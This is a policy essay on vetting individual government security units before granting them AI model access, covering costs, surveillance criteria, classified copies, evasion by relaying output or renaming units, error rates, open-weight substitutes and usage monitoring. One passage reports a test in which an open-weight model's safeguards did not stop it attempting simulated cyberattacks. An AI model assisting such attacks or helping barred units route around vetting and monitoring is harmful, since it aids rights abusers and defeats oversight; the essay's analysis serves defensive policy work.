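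Vetting by unit need not cost much. Congress provided $88 a case for Leahy vetting in 2024. Suppose a ministry has 50,000 employees in 250 offices. At that rate, checking every office would cost about $22,000, while checking every employee would cost $4.4 million. Embassy staff time would add to both. The scheme could therefore check every office and its commander, and check other employees individually only if they wanted the most sensitive capabilities, such as finding flaws in phones.

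When an office uses an AI model through a contractor's product, the model's developer may not know the office exists. The developer could require the contractor to name each office before switching the product on, and use a separate access key for each one. It could then cut off one police station without cutting off the contractor's other customers. This would not work if many offices shared one installation, such as a national police database that every station searches. The developer would have to clear all of them, or accept that some barred offices would use the model.

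### Which record counts

The violations that Leahy vetting covers should also bar a unit from any use of the AI model, since even translation and filing would help a unit that tortures prisoners.

Unlawful surveillance, which the Leahy list leaves out, should count as well. "Unlawful" can't just mean illegal in the buyer's country, because a government can legalize spying on its critics. The Google framework has better wording, which would forbid customers from profiling people from bulk data unless specific facts already pointed to those people individually, and from singling anyone out solely for their ethnicity, religion or political expression. A vetting body could ask whether an office had done either of these things in recent years, with any technology.

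The rule on bulk data is probably too broad for this purpose. Signals intelligence agencies in several democracies collect data in bulk, so few of the governments the scheme needed would support it if it barred them all. The rule against singling people out for their politics or religion would bar fewer agencies and still cover the worst cases.

Surveillance is also harder to prove than torture, because people usually don't know that an office has read their messages, whereas torture survivors know what happened to them. Evidence of surveillance tends to come from leaks, court cases or traces of spyware on a phone. Even with a standard of proof as low as Leahy's, a check for surveillance would probably catch a smaller share of offenders than a check for torture.

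Weaker evidence might justify a narrower penalty. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, suggests that software could detect sensitive requests and let only authorized users make them. An office accused of spying on journalists could then keep using AI to translate public documents, but not to analyze private messages or write hacking code. The hacking restriction seems more practical, because a private chat pasted in as plain text can look much like a public one.

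A cyber unit that a government created last year may have no record. Officials vetting it under the Leahy Law would find nothing against it and approve it. An AI scheme could check where the unit's commander and staff had worked before, then give the unit a year of provisional access to a hosted model with full logging. By the end of the year, the AI company would have a record of the unit's requests, whereas a rifle supplier gets no comparable information about its customers.

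### Who decides

Since June 2026 the American government has had a say in choosing some AI companies' customers. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers that the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, AP). The company said that such a process should not become the long-term default. CNBC cited two people who said that the administration was choosing which companies and other bodies got the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve private companies' releases.

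These restrictions concerned cyberattacks, not customers' human rights records, but unit vetting would raise the same question of who sets the criteria and who applies them. An executive order in June provided for "trusted partners", which get advanced models before the public does. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing them, and that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for which models the order covers and decides which models meet it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency wanted access to every model while taking a key role in the government's testing program. Because the NSA is also a customer, it would be judging itself and its closest foreign partners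 if it ran unit vetting.

Governments have information that nobody else has, including years of INVEST records and classified reports on foreign units. But Congress has been slow to extend unit vetting even to aid. In 2022 Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Chris Van Hollen proposed human rights vetting for the Defense Department's counterterrorism program under section 127e, but the final defense act left it out, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative. Leahy argued in ProPublica's *Leahy Calls for Expanding Human Rights Law to Cover US Intelligence Agencies* that intelligence agencies should also be barred from training and equipping abusers. A law covering private software sales would probably meet more resistance than either proposal, because American companies would lose revenue.

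An AI company could act without waiting for Congress. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the dangerous fiction of all lawful use* argues that companies have a responsibility under international human rights standards to investigate how a government customer may use their products, even when the government calls the use lawful. The Google framework would create a review body of seven senior staff: four from AI research, two from the company's public sector business and one with independent expertise. The body could not block a contract. An annual report to the company's AI staff would record how many times the chief executive overrode its findings. That might embarrass a chief executive whose researchers could easily find other jobs, but it would do little for people outside the company, who would not see the findings.

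Liu suggests that federally funded research centers, such as those MITRE runs, assess the government's testing of AI models, with officials keeping the final decision. Those centers don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, so they would be awkward judges of the department's partner forces.

A better arrangement would split the work. An independent body, funded by a small charge on every contract, would collect the evidence and decide whether it was credible. Companies would open or close accounts based on its decisions. Governments would submit information and could overrule a decision only in public and with reasons. An office would have no access until the body had decided, as in ordinary Leahy vetting, so delay would not favor the customer as it has favored Israel. The body would also need a deadline, or a company's rivals and a unit's enemies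 could keep a legitimate office waiting indefinitely.

### Rifles, hosted models and classified copies

An AI supplier that hosts its model has far more control after delivery than an arms supplier does. It loses much of that advantage when a copy of the model runs on a classified network.

| | Rifles | Hosted model | Copy on a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Whoever holds the rifles | People with accounts | Anyone the agency lets onto its network |
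| What the supplier can check | Serial numbers, during a visit | Volume of use, and the requests if the contract allows | Usually little after installation |
| How the supplier ends access | Takes the rifles back, which is rarely possible | Closes the accounts | Withholds the next version |
| What a barred unit can borrow | The rifles, which the lender then lacks | A password or the model's answers | A login or the model's answers |

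Even with hosted access, the company may see little of how an agency uses its AI. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organization Forethought, points out that government contracts often require the company to keep no data, which makes it hard for the company to police its customers. The American government's draft purchasing clause of March 2026 included an "eyes off" rule that limited human review of government data, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). Forethought wants the law to require governments to log their use of AI, with software sending suspicious cases to an oversight body such as a court or a congressional committee. For foreign customers, an auditor whom both the company and the government accepted could fill that role. The oversight body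 or auditor, rather than the company, would then have to read sensitive material such as a police force's case files.

The Google framework has stricter rules for classified copies. It would require cloud hosting for anything that involves targeting or profiling people, so that the company could monitor the system and suspend it. An agency could have a disconnected copy only for other work, and only after the company had removed the model's general abilities to target and profile. The goal is to make restoring those abilities not worth the effort. That could work for narrow skills such as designing explosives, but profiling is much harder to remove because it consists largely of reading messages, summarizing them and comparing people, which a model also needs to do for ordinary office work. Without those abilities, the model would be of little use to the agency.

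A company could instead supply copies that stop working unless it renews them every few months. An agency that failed a new check would keep its access only until the next renewal. Foreign armies would have reason to worry about a model that might stop during a war, and the American military is unlikely to accept such a copy at all. Under NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI in national security, no company may be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's approval, according to ML Strategies. The check before installation therefore matters most for disconnected copies and should be the strictest. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly proposes that as few people as possible have access to versions of a model with their built-in guarantees removed, and that auditors watch how they use them.

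### When a cleared office works for a barred one

A barred unit may be able to get a model's output without its own account. Suppose an interrogation unit records 300 interviews a day and sends the transcripts to a cleared analysis office in the same ministry. An officer there uploads them in one batch and sends back the model's 300 summaries, which include names and addresses. Nobody has shared a password, and the company's logs show an approved person in an approved office summarizing text. If the office had lent the unit 300 rifles, an inspector could have found the shortage by counting, but sharing summaries leaves no shortage to find.

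The company might notice the office processing more documents, for example 800 a day instead of the usual 500, but a new investigation could cause the same increase. The transcripts may include the name of the unit that made them, and an auditor who read a sample would find it unless someone had removed the names first.

The scheme could reduce the problem by treating the office's regular clients as users. The application would list every unit that commissions work from the office or receives its reports, and the vetting body would also check those units. The contract would forbid work for barred units, and an office that broke this rule would lose its own access. This would give the office a reason to refuse a barred unit's request, although its minister could order it to comply.

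Unit vetting suits a forensic laboratory with a handful of clients but works badly for a national intelligence agency, which exists to supply other agencies with intelligence. If one of the agency's 40 regular clients is a barred police unit, the vetting body can either refuse the whole agency or accept its promise not to share with that unit, which few outsiders could check. Unit vetting is therefore weakest for the offices with the most use for a model that reads messages.

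### Renamed offices and their rosters

Hosted access requires a list of named users, which gives the vetting body a better way to catch a renamed office than a name search. The body would check a unit again if it changed its name, merged or got a new commander, or if its user list changed suddenly, for example if a fifth of the accounts closed within a month.

The harder task is recognizing the members of a barred office when they apply under another name. The vetting body would keep every applicant's staff list, including the lists from applicants it refused. It could then compare each new list with those from refused applicants and refuse the new applicant if the overlap was large enough. If a barred office had never applied, the body would have no list and would depend on court files, leaks and human rights groups for at least the commander's name.

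Export officials have tried a rule of this kind for companies. Until September 2025, restrictions on a listed foreign company did not cover its legally separate subsidiaries, so it could trade through them. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) describes the replacement, which covered affiliates at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year, and it is due to return on November 10, 2026. Such a rule is easier to apply to companies, which have ownership records, than to police, because nobody publishes a register of which officers moved where.

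The vetting body would need each user's full name, date of birth, service or national identity number, and previous postings to match people reliably. Few governments would give such a list to an American company, because a leak could endanger the officers. An independent body could hold the list instead and tell the company only whether the unit had passed.

The body could also avoid holding readable lists. Governments would use the same secret key to turn each identity number into a string that can't easily be reversed, and submit the strings. Comparing two lists would then reveal only the people on both. Names would be unsuitable because a different spelling produces a completely different string. The key is needed because without it a thief could code every possible identity number and look for matches. A government could still leave people off its list, but requiring every user to log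 in with a submitted identity number would at least prevent missing officers from having accounts of their own.

### How many mistakes would it make?

Nobody knows how many security units are abusive or how often vetting catches them, so any calculation has to use invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 units apply, 5 percent are abusive, and vetting catches half of the abusive units but wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. Vetting then rejects 25 abusive units and wrongly rejects 19 others. Of the 956 units that pass, 25, or 2.6 percent, are abusive.

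Changing the assumptions changes the result a good deal:

| Assumptions, per 1,000 units | Abusive units refused | Abusive units missed | Clean units refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent abusive; catches half; flags 2 percent of the rest | 25 | 25 | 19 | 57 percent |
| 1 percent abusive, same check | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 percent |
| 20 percent abusive, same check | 100 | 100 | 16 | 86 percent |
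| 5 percent abusive; catches 80 percent; flags 5 percent of the rest | 40 | 10 | 48 | 45 percent |
| 5 percent abusive; catches 10 percent; flags 0.2 percent of the rest | 5 | 45 | 2 | 71 percent |

Even if a check is equally accurate everywhere, a larger share of its refusals will be mistakes in countries where few units are abusive. When only 1 percent are abusive, four out of five refusals fall on clean units. This is a reason to tell refused units what the allegation is and to let them appeal quickly.

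The fourth row shows a vetting body that refuses units on weaker evidence. Compared with the first row, it stops 15 more abusive units and wrongly refuses 29 more clean ones, or about two clean units for each extra abusive one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does. A forensic laboratory that waits two months for a tool is harmed much less than someone imprisoned after an abusive unit found them with the model's help. If appeals were quick, the weaker standard would be the better choice for hacking and surveillance tools. The case for it is weaker for a translation tool, because missing an abusive unit would do less harm.

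The last row, where seven units in 1,000 are refused, looks most like Leahy vetting. In fiscal year 2024, American officials stopped one case in 154 on human rights grounds. If 5 percent of the people and units in those cases had been abusive, the officials could have caught at most 13 percent of them, even if every refusal had been correct. Self-screening by host governments may make the true share much lower than 5 percent, which would raise that maximum. But an AI company that copied the Leahy process would have no evidence that it would catch half of all abusers.

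A unit that passed one year because nobody had documented its abuses will probably pass the next year for the same reason, so new sources of information are worth more than repeating the check. If yearly checks were independent and each caught half of the remaining abusers, only about six of the original 50 would be left after three rounds. Renaming units would also let more abusers through. If governments renamed ten of the 25 refused units in the first row and all ten then passed, 35 of the 50 abusive units would have access.

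### Open-weight substitutes

A refused unit can download an open-weight model, and the best of these are close behind the models it can't buy. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, about six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated a wider gap for hacking.

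A July test of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, shows what such a gap can mean in practice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tried the model on a simulated company network that needed 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 flaws in a browser component, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed about 20 times. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

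A police hacking team that was refused access would therefore always have capabilities perhaps half a year behind the newest models. Refusing an office that wants to read and summarize messages would matter much less, because open-weight models could do that work long before the current generation. On this evidence, unit vetting has the most effect on the newest hacking abilities and the least on mass surveillance, the use that most needs a control.

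Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That is far more than one AI chip can hold, so a small police office would need an expensive cluster of chips or a cloud provider to run it. A provider that checked its customers could refuse the office. The 2023 proposal on compute providers would give governments the same power to refuse, but it concerns very large amounts of computing and would miss an office that rented a few machines. Smaller open-weight models run on a single server, and no supplier could stop an office from using them.

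### What leverage remains

The Leahy laws put pressure on a government by withholding free assistance. AI customers usually pay, so a company that refuses one loses revenue, and a rival may take the contract. Microsoft's case suggests that a company acting alone will seldom change a unit's behavior by refusing to serve it.

A list would have more effect if several companies used it. If the leading American developers all refused the same offices, those offices would be left with open-weight models or Chinese companies. Competitors that agreed among themselves to refuse a customer could face antitrust complaints, which is another reason for the list to be maintained by an independent body or set by law.

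The supplier also has some leverage because it can threaten to cut off the ministry's other offices. A ministry with 250 offices on one contract might not risk access for 249 of them to help one barred interrogation unit. But it could give that unit an open-weight model without breaking its promise not to share the supplier's. So the threat can discourage sharing, but it gives the ministry little reason to prosecute anyone, which was the Leahy laws' other purpose.

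Refusals can also speed up the search for substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States, a longtime ally, might deny it GPS. Vetting individual units should provoke less of this than refusing whole countries, because most of a government's offices would keep their access, but a government whose intelligence service failed the check might still look for a substitute.

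A supplier has even less leverage over the American government, as the Anthropic case showed. An American company could hardly run unit checks on its own country's military unless Congress required them.

### Refusing whole countries

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to a running model. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans quickly enough, so it shut the models down for everybody. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and international access to Fable did not return until July 1. A scheme that listed offices and their accounts in advance would have let the company cut off some customers without affecting the rest.

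In the 1,000-unit example, refusing the whole country stops all 50 abusive units but wrongly refuses 950 clean ones, 50 times as many as the unit check does. The case for refusing the whole country is stronger when abuse is a government's policy. If 600 of the 1,000 units were abusive, a check that caught half of them would leave 300 with access. Refusing the whole country would stop all 600 but also refuse 400 clean units. It would be the better choice for someone who thought that giving an abusive unit access did much more harm than refusing a clean one.

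In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed export restrictions on military and police bodies in countries under an American arms embargo, and on intelligence agencies in more than 40 countries. A related rule on military and intelligence customers was still on the department's agenda in 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, trade remedy proceedings among rules on DOC docket*. The 2024 proposal would sort customers by country and type of agency, so a police force with a clean record in an embargoed country would face the same restrictions as an abusive one.

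Ten advocacy groups welcomed the proposal but wanted more countries on the police list. In Human Rights Watch's *Civil society joint comments* (2024), they warned that restricting a country's intelligence agency but not its police could create loopholes for companies and governments to exploit. Their example was Kyrgyzstan, where a police command center was expanding its use of facial recognition but would have escaped the police restrictions. The objection applies even more strongly to unit vetting, which leaves many more unrestricted offices through which a government can route its work. It is strong where agencies share data freely, but weaker where they compete and guard their files from one another, as police and intelligence services often do.

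### Watching uses

Monitoring how customers use a model can catch abusive units that vetting can't. A new unit has no record, and an old one may have abused people without leaving evidence. If either asked a hosted model to rank opposition activists by influence, software could flag the request. Of the 25 abusive units that passed vetting in the first calculation, monitoring might expose ten, leaving 15, which is fewer than either method would leave by itself.

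Reviewing flagged requests takes staff, however. If each of the 956 approved units sends 1,000 requests a day and software flags one in 1,000, reviewers would have 956 flags to read every day. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 20 people, all of whom would be reading sensitive police and military material. Many requests would also be ambiguous, since a detective investigating threats against a politician and an officer persecuting that politician's supporters may ask for the same list of names.

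Monitoring also misses an office that uses a model only for innocent tasks and commits its abuses elsewhere. Laws that restrict how models are used have the same limit. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress began drafting such laws after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. These laws could stop the military from using a model to watch Americans without affecting which foreign units its staff shared the results with.

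For hosted models, a check of an office's past conduct should be combined with monitoring, because the logs show what the office does after it gets access. On a classified network, the company often has no logs to read, so it mostly has to choose between vetting the office, refusing the country, and trusting the customer's promises.
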